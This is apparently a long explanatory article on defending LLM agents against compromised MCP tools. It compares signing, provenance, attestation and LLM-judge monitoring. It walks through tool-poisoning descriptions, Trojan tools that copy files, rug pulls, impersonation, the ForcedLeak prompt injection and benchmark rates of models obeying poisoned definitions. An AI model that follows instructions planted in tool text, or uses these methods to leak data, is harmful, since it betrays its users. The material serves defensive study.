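# Defences against compromised tools in LLM agent systems: cryptographic verification and semantic monitoring

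## How agents use tools and where a tool can be checked

A large language model (LLM) on its own produces text. An LLM agent is a program that gives the model a task and lets it act through tools, which are functions that read a file, query a database, send a message or look up a price. Third parties write, host and update many of these tools. A compromised tool is one whose text, code or output works against the user. It can mislead the model or do harm directly while it runs. One defence, cryptographic verification, establishes who published a tool and whether it has changed since. Another, semantic monitoring, uses a separate component, often a second language model, to check what passes between the agent and its tools for signs of manipulation. The attacks each defence can catch depend on which parts of a tool it can examine and when.

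Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, describes it as the de facto standard for the job. In July 2026 the release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026) put downloads of the main software kits at close to half a billion a month. (Automated builds download packages too, so the number of people behind that figure is much smaller.)

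The architecture guide from Model Context Protocol (2026) describes the protocol's three roles: host, server and client. The host is the AI application that the user runs. A server is a program that offers tools, wherever it runs. The host creates a client for each server to carry messages between them. The model never exchanges messages with a server directly. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) points out that everything passes through the host, which makes the host the natural place for a security check.

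Suppose a small design studio uses an agent to prepare invoices. The agent reads the record of hours worked, drafts the invoice and, when a customer pays in another currency, calls a third-party currency converter. For now, the converter works as described and does nothing else.

### One call from start to finish

The client first sends the server a request named `tools/list`. The server replies with a definition for each tool it offers. The converter's might look like this:

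```json
{
  "name": "convert_currency",
  "description": "Convert an amount of money at today's rate",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "amount": { "type": "number" },
      "from": { "type": "string" },
      "to": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["amount", "from", "to"]
  }
}
```

The host collects the tool definitions from all its servers into one registry and includes them in the model's context, the text the model reads before producing its next output. The context now contains the description written by the converter's publisher, alongside the studio's own instructions and the definitions of its email and file tools. In *Exposed by Design*, a security study of MCP servers on the public internet, Padilla (2026) traces several kinds of vulnerability to this arrangement, in which the model treats a stranger's description as trusted context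 and acts on it.

Suppose the invoice comes to 2,400 euros and the customer pays in dollars. The model proposes a call by producing the tool's name and a set of arguments. It runs nothing. The host takes the proposal, and the client sends it to the server as a `tools/call` request with this content:

```json
{
  "name": "convert_currency",
  "arguments": { "amount": 2400, "from": "EUR", "to": "USD" }
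}
```

Only now does the tool's code run. The converter asks a rate service for the current rate, say 1.15, multiplies, and returns a result:

```json
{
  "content": [
    { "type": "text", "text": "2400 EUR = 2760 USD, rate 1.15" }
  ],
  "isError": false
}
```

The host adds this text to the model's context, and the model writes 2,760 dollars on the invoice.

Servers have other ways to put text in front of the model or the user. The Model Context Protocol specification page *Tools* (2026) recommends that clients pass a tool's error messages to the model so that it can correct its arguments and try again. A server may also respond to a call by asking for more information. The client then asks the user and repeats the call with the answer. An honest converter might use this to ask which day's rate the customer agreed to.

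Before its July 2026 revision, the protocol opened each connection with a handshake and kept a session alive. Each request is now independent and can go to any copy of the server, so two conversions a second apart may run on different machines. Tool lists now also include a hint about how long a client may reuse them, which is five minutes in the protocol's example. During that time, a host may be using definitions that the publisher has already replaced.

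### Definition, implementation and result

People loosely call three separate things "the tool". The tool definition is the name, description and input schema that the model reads when choosing a tool. The protocol's definition object can also include other fields, such as icons and a display title. The tool implementation is the code that runs when the call arrives, which the model normally never sees. The tool result is whatever the call returns.

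The protocol does little to ensure that a tool's description, code and results agree. A publisher may add an output schema, which formally describes what results should look like. The specification then requires the server to conform to the schema and recommends that the client check that it does. This constrains the form of a result but not its accuracy, so a schema that requires a number accepts both 2,760 and 27.60. The protocol also does not establish whether the code does what the description says.

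Where the server runs determines who controls each part, which makes a large difference to a defender. A local server is a program that the client launches on the user's own machine, and the two exchange messages through the program's standard input and output. A remote server receives the same messages over HTTP, the protocol of the web, and usually runs on a cloud platform the publisher chooses. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) states that messages mean the same over both connections, so the model can use either kind of server in the same way.

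| | Local server | Publisher's remote server |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The publisher writes it, and the copy on the user's machine sends it | The publisher can change it between one listing and the next |
| Implementation | The publisher writes it, but the user holds the files and can inspect them | The publisher holds and runs it, and the user sees only messages |
| Result | The user's machine computes it, here from a rate that an outside service supplies | The publisher's machine computes it out of the user's sight |

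The user does not fully control a local copy. Padilla notes that most local servers are packages from the public software registries npm and PyPI, and a launch command that names no exact version can pick up a newer release that nobody chose to install. A local server also runs under the user's identity and can reach the user's files. A remote converter cannot directly access the studio's disk, but its publisher sees every argument the agent sends. The NSA still prefers local servers for private data because they reduce the risk of a leak.

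When the studio uses a remote server, the publisher can change or withdraw it at any time. Padilla confirmed 464 live servers in one scan and found that 41.6 percent of them were missing from the next, about three days later. The scans covered servers that could be found on the open internet, many of them probably experiments, and disappearing is not in itself malicious. Still, the server at a given address may not be the one that someone reviewed a week earlier.

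### Hashes, signatures and judges

A hash is a short fingerprint of some data. Anyone can compute it, and any change to the data changes it. Under SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. If the studio stores the hash of the converter's definition when it approves the tool, it can recompute the hash before each use to check whether the definition has changed. A mismatch doesn't show whether the change matters, because a corrected spelling mistake and a malicious rewrite both produce one.

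A hash also doesn't show who published the data. To show this, a publisher makes a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret and gives everyone the public key. The publisher uses the private key to compute a digital signature from the data's hash, and anyone with the public key can check that signature.

The arithmetic of RSA, one common method, fits on a napkin if the numbers are small enough. Let the public key be the pair (33, 3) and the private key be 7, and suppose that the converter's package has the hash 4. To sign, the publisher raises 4 to the power 7 and keeps the remainder after division by 33:

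4⁷ = 16,384 = 496 × 33 + 16, so the signature is 16.

To verify, the studio raises the signature to the power 3 and again divides by 33:

16³ = 4,096 = 124 × 33 + 4, which gives back the hash 4.

If somebody alters the package on its way to the studio and its hash becomes 5, the old signature still yields 4, so the check fails. The attacker would need the private key to sign the altered package. The key is easy to find in this toy version, because 33 is 3 times 11 and anyone who knows the factors can compute the key. Real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, which nobody knows how to factor.

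A valid signature establishes that someone with the private key signed exactly this data. The MCP literature more often discusses a different kind of authentication, in which a server checks the credentials of whoever calls it. Padilla reports that 91.8 percent of the 414 servers he tested lacked OAuth, a standard for such checks. The studio, however, wants to know whose converter it is calling. Gaire and colleagues recommend signed packages or signed tool definitions for this purpose, where feasible.

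Unlike either of these techniques, an LLM judge interprets the text. It is a second model that receives a piece of text and a question about it, and returns a verdict. The studio could give a judge the converter's description and ask whether it requests anything that a currency conversion does not need. The answer should be no for the description above, and yes for one that also told the agent to include the customer's bank password. The judge could recognise the password request as unnecessary without having seen that wording before and without an approved version to compare. Two computers always compute the same hash from the same text, whereas a judge's verdict is an estimate, which can miss a harmful text or flag a harmless one. For example, a strict judge might flag a harmless converter that asked for the invoice date to apply that day's rate. The share of harmless items that a detector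 flags is its false-positive rate, and even a low rate can cause frequent false alarms when a tool runs hundreds of times a day.

### Five points for a check

A defender can check a tool when it is admitted or updated, before it is called, while it runs and when it returns a result. Different parts of the system can do the checking. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a taxonomy that maps 13 defence mechanisms against 49 attacks, is organised by which part is responsible for enforcement, such as the registry that distributes tools, the host, the client or the server.

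Admission is the decision to let an agent use a tool for the first time. Nothing has run yet, and the studio has time to verify the signature on the converter's package, record the hashes and have a judge read the definition. If the server is local, the studio can also read its code. The NSA advises organisations that have a code audit process to apply the strictest profile to MCP servers. If the server is remote, the studio has no code to read and must base its approval on the definition, the publisher's identity and perhaps some trial calls.

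A tool's executable code can change after an agent framework has come to trust it, a problem that *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) calls the "tool update gap". According to the NSA, a server the user already trusts can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without a fresh approval, and the user may never be told. MCP can notify clients when the tool list changes, but the client must subscribe, delivery is best-effort, and the server controls when notifications are sent. The architecture guide therefore tells clients to keep polling the list as well. Even perfect polling detects only changes to a tool's definition. If the publisher rewrites the rate lookup's code but leaves its description alone, the list and its hash stay the same. The studio can check for changes to the files on a local server, but it has no access to those on a remote one.

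The host's last chance to stop data from leaving is to check the proposed arguments before it sends them. A simple rule can confirm that the amount is a positive number and that both currency codes have three letters, and a judge can assess whether the call makes sense for an invoice. The specification recommends that a human be able to deny calls and that clients show the inputs to the user first, but an application can ignore these recommendations. Gaire and colleagues describe human approval as the "primary (and often single) line of defense" in current practice. Since July 2026, requests to remote servers also carry the tool's name in an HTTP header, so a gateway on the studio's network can block a tool without opening the message. A gateway that reads only that header can identify `convert_currency` but cannot check its arguments.

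Checks during execution apply to the tool's behaviour rather than its text. The converter needs access to the rate service's network address and to none of the studio's files. Confinement means enforcing such limits while the tool runs. The NSA recommends using the isolation features built into operating systems, together with an outgoing proxy that permits only specified addresses. If the converter then tries to open the customer folder, the operating system blocks it, regardless of the tool's description. The studio can enforce these limits on a local server but has to rely on the publisher to do so on a remote one.

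The last place to check a tool is its result, after the server has answered and before the text enters the model's context. The NSA advises treating every output as untrusted input to the next step, even when it comes from a vetted component. The studio can check the result's shape against the schema, have a judge look for instructions hidden among the figures, and compare the rate with a second source. Only the comparison would catch a rate that is simply wrong. The converter's code has already run by this stage, so checking the result can keep a bad figure off the invoice but cannot recover a file that the converter has sent elsewhere.

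## What it means for a tool to be compromised

Suppose the studio's converter returns a rate of 1.127 on a day when the true rate is 1.15, so the studio loses 55.20 dollars on the 2,400-euro invoice. The publisher may have made a mistake, for example by reading rates from a file that stopped updating last week. Or the publisher may have deliberately lowered the rate by two percent as a favour to the customer. The studio receives the same text either way, but the tool is compromised only if the error is deliberate.

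A tool is compromised when someone who controls part of it makes it work against its user. That person is often the publisher, but can also be someone who has taken over the publisher's account or who maintains a library that the tool's code relies on. This definition depends on intent, which no check can observe, so defenders have to rely on what they can observe, such as who published a currency conversion tool and whether its code does anything that converting currency does not require.

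### Faults, vulnerabilities and other people's text

An honest fault harms the user by accident. Checking the converter against a second source cannot tell a stale rate from a dishonest one.

A vulnerable tool has a weakness that an attacker could exploit, though its publisher means no harm. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) describes research by Glow Labs on coding agents that installed abandoned MCP servers, usually because the model's training data contained an old package name. Glow Labs found four high-severity flaws in those servers, the worst in one that lets an agent operate a web browser. Hostile text could lead the agent to run any command on the machine, though nobody had yet seen an attacker use this flaw. The maintainers archived the code in May 2025 and will not fix the flaw there. A hash check would pass such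 a server, because nobody has altered its code.

A tool that works as intended can also return hostile text that someone else wrote. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) describes the ForcedLeak case, in which someone typed instructions into a public sales-enquiry form. The form stored them as a customer record in the customer-management software Salesforce. When an employee asked Salesforce's agent to process the enquiry, the agent followed the instructions and sent out sensitive records. Text that steers a model in this way is called a prompt injection. Salesforce had returned the record as it was stored, so replacing the software with a verified copy would not have helped.

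Surveys of agent tools often count malicious tools and careless mistakes together. Snyk, which sells security products, examined about 4,000 agent skills (files of instructions that an agent loads) and found at least one security flaw in 1,467 of them. The flaws ranged from malware to passwords carelessly left in the code, so the total is not a count of compromised skills. Scanners also disagree widely about MCP servers. *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (Schipper, 2026) cites *Rethinking MCP Security*, a July 2026 study in which existing scanners rated 96.89 percent of servers as risky. *Rethinking MCP Security* judged those ratings unreliable. Schipper's own scanner puts 63 percent of servers in its lowest risk band.

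### Three bad converters

An attacker can alter a tool's definition, its implementation or its result. Each version of the converter below has one of these alterations and looks normal to a user who only skims the finished invoice.

Converter A's code is not malicious and returns correct rates, but its description contains an extra sentence telling the model to send the publisher a copy of every invoice it emails. If the model follows this instruction, the studio's email tool sends the copy, and the converter's own code never handles an invoice. Placing instructions to the model in a tool definition is called tool poisoning.

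Converter B has the original description and returns the correct 2,760 dollars, but its code also reads the studio's invoice folder and sends the files to another address. The copying appears in neither the definition nor the result, so nothing unusual reaches the model. This works only if B is a local server. The publisher of a remote converter would have to get the agent to send the invoices, perhaps by adding an argument to the input schema, where the studio could see it.

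Converter C has the original description, reads no files and contacts only the rate service, but it returns a figure based on a rate of 1.127 instead of 1.15. Its code may have been altered, but someone who controls the rate service could also produce the same wrong figure without changing any file on the studio's machine.

| | Definition | Implementation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest converter | Describes a conversion | Looks up the rate and multiplies | Correct |
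| Converter A | Also contains instructions to the model | Honest | Correct |
| Converter B | Same as the honest one | Also copies invoices elsewhere | Correct |
| Converter C | Same as the honest one | Uses a wrong rate, from its own code or from the rate service | Wrong |

### Before or after admission

Any of these alterations can be present when the studio approves the converter, or can be introduced later. A harmful change to a tool after its approval is called a rug pull. Defenders can compare the changed tool with its earlier, harmless version, which they can't do if the tool was harmful from the start.

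An attacker made such a change in September 2026 to MemOS, open-source software that gives agents a memory. *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* (Zanki, 2026) reported that two MemOS packages had begun to install programs that send developers' secrets to an outsider. According to SC Media's *MemTensor npm, PyPI packages compromised with cross-platform credential stealer*, the attacker published three malicious versions of one package and one of the other. The three came from an account that had previously published legitimate versions, which suggests that someone had taken it over. That package ran the malicious program when the agent software started and each time the agent consulted its memory, and it also exposed users' prompts to the attacker. Socket, the security company that published Zanki's report, advised users to pin the last safe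 versions (accept only those exact versions) and to replace every password and key that the program could have reached. A user who only updated the package, as for an ordinary bug, would have left the attacker with working passwords.

A tool's implementation also includes the libraries it uses, most of which its publisher did not write. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) describes a server that an administrator had pinned to a single release. Over five weeks it ran with 15 different sets of libraries, and 23 of its 69 packages changed version. These changes were routine, but an attacker who took over one of those packages could have turned the honest converter into converter B without any action by the converter's publisher.

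### A copied name and description

Someone could publish another converter that copies the honest one's name, description and input schema character for character. The two definitions would have the same hash, and the model would have no basis for telling them apart. An LLM judge that approved the honest description should also approve the copy. The two tools differ in who controls the code. The impersonator can steal files, as converter B does, or return wrong rates, as converter C does. It can also behave perfectly until enough people have installed it.

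A malicious tool can be chosen in place of a legitimate one if their names are merely similar. *Package security problems for AI agents* (2026) describes packages whose names differ by one character from those of popular MCP servers, so that an agent searching for a tool installs the wrong one. It also describes a malicious tool named `report` that an agent's registry selects ahead of the legitimate `report_finance`. In both cases the user may have made no mistake, because the software chose the tool.

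An attacker can impersonate a remote server by taking over its address. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), an article by a researcher at the security company OX Security, covers 15,465 publicly listed MCP servers at 5,095 hostnames. Six of the hostnames were on expired domains that anyone could register for 4 to 12 dollars a year. Whoever registered one of these domains would receive requests from every agent still set to call the old server. Users would not have to install anything, because their agents already trust the address.

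Some attackers combine impersonation with a later change. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Zenity Labs found attackers had cloned existing agent skills and later added code to steal passwords. One family of these skills had reached 1.7 million downloads. Someone who reviewed a clone before the change would have found nothing harmful in its code, because the only problem at that stage was that it came from someone other than the original publisher.

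### How often models obeyed a poisoned definition

Converter A does harm only if the model follows the extra sentence. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models follow such instructions. The researchers started from 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools and wrote additional tools whose descriptions contained instructions to the model. In each test, they placed one poisoned definition in the model's context alongside the server's legitimate ones, gave the model an ordinary request, and recorded which tool calls it proposed. They counted an attack as successful only if the model proposed to use a legitimate tool for the attacker's purpose. The poisoned tool never had to run, so Converter A could leak the studio's invoices even in a month when every customer pays in euros and the agent converts nothing.

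The paper reports 1,348 test cases, but its breakdown by type of attack adds up to 1,497. Its 20 "agents" are 16 models, four of which were tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning. On average, 36.5 percent of the attacks succeeded, with rates ranging from 5.1 percent for Qwen3-14b without reasoning to 72.8 percent for OpenAI's o1-mini. These rates count only valid responses, since some models often produced unusable output.

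Greater ability did not protect the models, and in some comparisons it made them more vulnerable. Turning on reasoning raised the attack success rate for all four Qwen3 models, from 14.0 to 41.8 percent for the smallest. Wang and colleagues attribute this to better instruction-following, which also makes a model more likely to follow instructions in a tool description written by a stranger. The most successful attacks, which worked 46.7 percent of the time, kept the user's requested action but changed one detail, such as the recipient of an email.

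Few attacks failed because the model noticed them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at less than 3 percent. Usually the model carried out the user's request as if the extra text were not there. In 18.9 percent of the failures, the model tried to call the poisoned tool. Wang and colleagues did not count these attacks as successful, but they would have been if the tool's code had also been malicious.

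They also took hostile texts from InjecAgent, an earlier benchmark that places its attacks in tool results, and put them into tool definitions. On Qwen3-8b with reasoning, these attacks succeeded 0.1 percent of the time, compared with 41.8 percent for attacks written for definitions. A model can therefore look safe when tested with borrowed attacks and still obey instructions written for the place where they appear.

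The figures describe 16 models from 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since released several generations of successors. *A daily scan for poisoned and rug-pulled MCP tools* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) cites a newer comparison across agent frameworks, in which 22.9 percent of attacks succeeded when the framework added no defences. That is lower than the MCPTox average, but the two tests used different attacks, so the difference is only weak evidence that models have become more resistant.

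### Harmful code and the scanners that look for it

Converter B's harm is in its code, where the model's obedience makes no difference. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalTool*, studied what such code can do and whether existing scanners find it. They list 13 harmful behaviours and group them by the property that each one violates:

- Confidentiality: sending the tool's inputs to an outsider, saving them locally for later collection, sending local files out, searching for passwords, and misusing the passwords found.
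- Integrity: writing false records into the agent's memory, deleting files, deleting database records, and downloading an attacker's program.
- Availability: occupying the processor, occupying the graphics processor, delaying the response, and encrypting the agent's files.

Because a tool runs with the agent's privileges, many of these behaviours involve the agent's stored memory, documents and passwords. The list includes sending out local files, as converter B does. Returning a false answer, as converter C does, is not among the 13 behaviours, so the study does not apply to converter C.

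Hu and colleagues used language models to write 100 tools for each behaviour. They then inserted the harmful code into 5,727 real tools to make what they call Trojan tools, which do harm while still doing their advertised job. They ran 130 of these by hand, and all of them did both. A trial run that only checks whether the converter gives the right answer would also pass converter B.

The researchers tested six scanners on the Trojan tools and on 1,147 repositories of harmless tools. VirusTotal combines many antivirus products, Bandit and Semgrep search source code for suspicious patterns, and the other three use a language model to examine a tool's code and description. The middle column of the table gives results for Trojan tools that send local files out, as converter B does. The right-hand column combines the study's separate false-positive rates for each category of tool into one.

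| Scanner | Trojan tools missed | Harmless repositories flagged |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 99% | 0% |
| Bandit | 13% | 63% |
| Semgrep | 60% | 17% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 49% | 38% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 20% | 0.6% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 36% | 36% |
| Flagged by any of the six | 7.5% | 66% |

If a marketplace offered 1,000 tools and ten of them behaved like converter B, all six scanners together would, at these rates, catch about nine of the ten and also flag about 650 harmless tools. Someone would have to read about 660 tools to find the nine. The Cisco scanner alone would catch eight and flag only about six harmless tools. However, relying on it would require knowing in advance which kind of harm to expect, because it missed 90 percent of the Trojan tools that searched for passwords and every one that wrote false records into the agent's memory.

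Two of the researchers read 200 of the flagged tools to check whether any of the supposedly harmless ones were malicious, which would make the scanners look worse than they are. They found no explicit malicious behaviour. The harmful code came from a generator and acted on synthetic data, so the miss rates may differ for attacks that people write. Hu and colleagues suggest comparing a tool's description with what its code does. This would suit converter B, whose description gives no reason for opening the invoice folder. Like the scanners that read source code, this comparison works only on tools whose code is available.

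### What OX Security found in public registries

OX Security examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026 for its report *Plug and Pray*, including npm and PyPI packages, MCP servers and agent skills. OX sells security products and benefits when companies worry about their tools. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OX found a source owner for 70 percent of MCP servers, compared with 93 percent of npm packages. OX also found that 67 percent of the servers ran on infrastructure that the publisher controls, where outsiders cannot verify which code is running.

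The magazine does not specify whether these percentages refer to all the MCP servers that OX examined or only to those it flagged as suspicious. If 30 percent of all MCP servers have no identifiable owner, the studio will often be unable to find out who owns the converter it calls, but if the figure covers only suspicious servers, it describes a group whose owners would be expected to hide their identity. The total of 542,207 does not resolve the question, because it combines four kinds of component.

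Prompt injection or tool poisoning, the method of converter A, appeared in 22 percent of the flagged MCP servers, and code that runs as soon as someone installs or loads the package appeared in 16 percent. Both are shares of flagged servers, so they do not measure how common such attacks are among all servers. Hu and colleagues cite a separate study that found malicious tools to be rare.

OX also reports that 82 percent were malicious in the first version it observed, presumably meaning 82 percent of the malicious servers rather than of all MCP servers. A few of these may have had a clean version before OX began to look, but the figure still suggests that rug pulls account for a minority of the malicious servers OX found. If the studio admitted a server that was already malicious and stored its hash, every later comparison would match.

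## Verifying a tool's publisher and integrity

A marketplace's "verified" label on the converter could mean that a known publisher signed it, that nobody has altered it since an earlier review, that its program was built from the publisher's public source code, or that its program is the one now running on the server. Each claim rests on different evidence, so a tool can satisfy any one of them and fail the others.

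| Claim | Evidence | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| This publisher signed it | A digital signature that fits the publisher's public key | The publisher is dishonest, or a thief has the private key |
| It is unaltered | A hash that matches one recorded earlier | The recorded version was already harmful |
| It comes from this source code | Build provenance, a signed record from the service that built the program | The source code is harmful |
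| This code is running now | Hardware attestation, a measurement signed by the machine's processor | The code is harmful, or works from false data |

Signatures and hashes work on any data, including a tool definition, but build provenance concerns only the tool's implementation. Users install a package that a build process produces from the publisher's source code, so clean public source code doesn't guarantee a clean package. The build service signs an attestation linking the package to its source. *From unknown to verified*, an article by the software company Stacklok, divides an attestation into a subject (the software) and a predicate (the claims about it). For the converter, the subject would be the package's hash, and the predicate would name the source repository, the exact revision and the build service.

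SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework that defines a common format for such records. Sigstore, an open-source project, makes signing them easier because publishers don't have to guard a private key for years. They log in with an existing account, receive a certificate valid for a few minutes, sign the record, and add an entry to a public log. If the package's hash matches the subject of a valid record, the studio knows which source code to read, but it still has to read that code. The record also doesn't cover libraries that the installer fetches later.

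The studio can hash a local converter's files before launching them. For a remote converter, even a perfect provenance record doesn't show whether the publisher's server is running that package. Hardware attestation can verify this on machines with a suitable processor. The studio sends a fresh random number. The processor hashes the program loaded into a protected area of memory and signs that hash together with the random number, using a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. The random number prevents the server from reusing an old signed statement. The studio then compares the hash with the one in the provenance record. It must also ensure that its later requests reach the same program, for example by having the program include its connection key in the signed statement.

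This would suit the many MCP servers that run on their publishers' infrastructure. However, it makes the studio depend on the chip manufacturer, and it doesn't check the exchange rate that the program receives from outside. Two of the MCP proposals discussed below have "attest" in their names, but there the word refers to a signed document about a server and involves no measurement by a processor.

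### Signing the converter's definition

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, an extension to MCP in which the publisher signs every version of a tool definition. The signature covers the tool's name, description, input and output schemas, version number and required permissions.

Before signing anything, the two sides need a canonical form, a single agreed way of writing the definition down. Two programs can write the same JSON with the fields in a different order or with different spacing, and a hash treats the two as different data. Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, solves this for another kind of document by sorting the fields alphabetically and fixing everything else about the layout. Applied to the converter's definition, the same approach gives one long line (broken here to fit):

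```
{"description":"Convert an amount of money at today's rate",
"inputSchema":{"properties":{"amount":{"type":"number"},
"from":{"type":"string"},"to":{"type":"string"}},
"required":["amount","from","to"],"type":"object"},
"name":"convert_currency"}
```

The publisher hashes this line and signs the hash. A toy hash makes it possible to follow what happens next by hand. Number the letters from a = 1 to z = 26, add up the letters of the description, and keep the remainder after division by 33. "Convert an amount of money at today's rate" adds up to 438, which is 13 × 33 + 9, so its toy hash is 9. With the same toy keys as before, 7 for signing and (33, 3) for checking, the publisher computes:

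9⁷ = 4,782,969 = 144,938 × 33 + 15, so the signature is 15.

The studio checks it:

15³ = 3,375 = 102 × 33 + 9, which matches the hash.

Now one word changes, and the description promises "Monday's rate" instead of "today's rate". The letters add up to 445, and the toy hash becomes 16. If someone altered the word without the publisher's key, they can only attach the old signature, which still yields 9, and the check fails. If the publisher made the change, it can sign again:

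16⁷ = 268,435,456 = 8,134,407 × 33 + 25, so the new signature is 25.

25³ = 15,625 = 473 × 33 + 16, which matches the new hash.

The signature is now valid, but the hash differs from the 9 that the studio stored when it approved the tool. The studio can therefore tell an outsider's edit from the publisher's own, though a person or an LLM judge still has to decide whether the new wording is harmless. (The toy hash is useless for real protection, because rearranging the letters leaves it unchanged and one text in 33 would match by luck. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, and nobody has yet found two texts that share one.)

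The software project Assay stores separate hashes of a tool's input schema and its description, according to its *ADR 011 Tool Signing*. If only the description's hash changes, a reviewer knows to look at the tool's wording rather than its arguments.

### Getting the right key, and withdrawing it

Signature checks protect the studio only if it gets the public key by a route that an impersonator doesn't control. Otherwise, the impersonator can generate a key pair, copy the honest converter's definition, sign the copy and serve it with the matching public key, and every check will succeed. Bhatt and colleagues suggest shipping the key with the host application, keeping it in a trusted registry, or relying on a certificate authority, an organisation that signs statements about which key belongs to whom.

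The host also has to check the signature before adding the tool's definition to the model's context. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) describes how a malicious server can attack before the agent calls any of its tools, because listing the tools is enough to put their descriptions into that context. Checking the signature at the first call is therefore too late to prevent this attack.

After a successful check, the ETDI client prompts the user to approve the tool and stores the version number and hash. It prompts again if a later definition has a higher version number, or the same number but a different hash. A lower number produces a warning, and the user's policy determines what happens next. The version number matters because an old signature remains valid, so someone could still serve a flawed definition with its original signature after the publisher has replaced it.

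A signing scheme also needs a way to revoke keys. Assay's *Tool Signing Specification v1* (2026), a draft format for signed MCP tool definitions, lets a host verify a tool offline, which is fast and private. But a host that never goes online can't learn that a key has been stolen. AttestMCP, proposed in *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026), has certificate authorities publish shared lists of revoked certificates. It aims to revoke a certificate within four hours in an emergency, such as a stolen npm account, and within a day otherwise, with hosts refreshing their revocation information every hour. Under those targets, a host could keep accepting a stolen certificate for about five hours. Metere's design currently gives each signing key only an expiry date and leaves online revocation to future work.

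When a publisher revokes a stolen key, users need to know which older signatures are still valid. A thief who has the key can put any date on what they sign, so users can't tell from the signature alone whether it was made before or after the theft. An independent record of the time, such as Sigstore's public log, lets the publisher keep the older releases valid and reject the rest.

### What four proposals sign

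ETDI, AttestMCP, Metere's Attested Tool-Server Admission (ATSA) and the Secure Model Context Protocol (SMCP) all add cryptographic checks to MCP. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed SMCP as a broader framework for identity, access rules and audit records.

| | What the cryptography covers | Who vouches for the key | When the check happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETDI | Each version of a tool definition | The publisher, or an identity provider | When the client discovers the tool, and again when its definition changes |
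| ATSA | A document about the server and how sensitive the data it handles may be | The organisation that runs the host | Before the first call, then at each call |
| AttestMCP | A certificate listing the server's types of capability, plus every message | Companies that make agent platforms | Certificate and message, with the certificate check cached |
| SMCP | Identity credentials for all participants, plus tool results | A shared registry of trusted components | At the start of a session, with an access decision at each call |

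Only ETDI clearly signs the words the model reads. If the converter's publisher changed "today's" to "Monday's", ETDI would detect the change, but the signed documents in ATSA and AttestMCP would stay the same. AttestMCP's certificate, for instance, lists "tools" as something a server may offer but does not name any of them. In SMCP, a significant change to a server's capabilities is supposed to trigger a registry update, but this depends on somebody reporting the change.

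ATSA adds a list of permitted tools for each server. If the studio allows only `convert_currency`, the host refuses a call to any other name before it sends anything. This limits what a manipulated model can do, but the host compares only names. Metere also lets the server's tool list inform the model's options, so a forbidden tool's description can still reach the model and mislead it, as in the MCPTox experiments. Metere acknowledges that admission is a one-time check and expects a separate monitor to watch for later changes to definitions.

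ETDI protects less against rug pulls than Bhatt and colleagues suggest. They illustrate the problem with a wallpaper tool whose publisher rewrites the server's code to search the user's documents but still labels it version 1.0. They propose requiring a new signed version for any change, and including in the tool's definition a hash of its API contract, a formal description of the requests it accepts and the answers it gives. But the altered wallpaper tool can accept the same requests and give the same answers, so its publisher can leave the contract, the definition and the signature untouched and not announce a new version. Converter B would pass ETDI's checks for the same reason.

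Bhatt and colleagues also use "tool poisoning" to mean impersonation, where a malicious tool poses as a legitimate one. ETDI addresses impersonation, but it doesn't stop converter A's publisher from signing a description that contains instructions to the model.

### Who vouches for the key

In the simplest form of ETDI, the client already has the publisher's key. The OAuth version adds an identity provider, the kind of service behind a "log in with Google" button. The provider issues a signed token that names the tool, its version and its permissions, and the client accepts tokens only from providers it trusts. The client then doesn't need a key for every publisher, and the provider can revoke a tool's credentials centrally.

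ATSA leaves the decision to the organisation that runs the host. It keeps a fixed list of keys, each with the levels of data sensitivity that its owner may vouch for. A key approved for internal data can't be used to approve a server for restricted data, even if the signature is valid. In the strict version, the list locks when the host starts, so an agent manipulated by hostile text can't add a key. Few servers publish the document that ATSA looks for, though. Google's Gmail server doesn't, and Metere's own deployment uses a locally signed manifest instead. That signature shows that the host's operator chose to use the server, not that Google vouched for it.

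AttestMCP gives the role to platform vendors such as Anthropic, Cursor and JetBrains. A company would prove that it controls its web domain, and an open-source developer would prove control of an npm or PyPI account. SMCP's registry requires more, including descriptions of what a component does, supporting documents and, for an agent, hashes of its code and libraries. Competing companies would have to cooperate a good deal before the studio could use either system.

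The published evidence for these designs varies. Bhatt and colleagues provide demonstration code but no measurements. Hou and colleagues work through practical cases and map threats to controls. Metere had a language model generate 27,025 different tool names meant to slip past the list of permitted tools, along with 14,378 forged documents, and the software refused all of them. He rightly calls this coverage rather than a success rate, because the list of permitted tools requires an exact match and the generating model had no signing key, so a correct program could hardly have let any through. A smaller set of tests was more informative because it exposed a flaw in an earlier version, which did not tie a signed document to a particular server. A document can now list the addresses it is valid for, but this is optional, and a copy of a document without such a list still verifies at another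 address.

All four designs predate the July 2026 revision of MCP, which removed the opening handshake and the protocol's sessions (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). SMCP attaches its security information to a session, and ATSA delivers its document either in the handshake or as a file at a fixed web address. Both would need some adaptation, although ATSA's file method still works.

### The AttestMCP experiment

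Maloyan and Namiot report that AttestMCP cut the success rate of attacks from 52.8 to 12.4 percent, a large effect for a security extension. In the abstract, they credit this to "capability attestation and message authentication", but the details support a different explanation.

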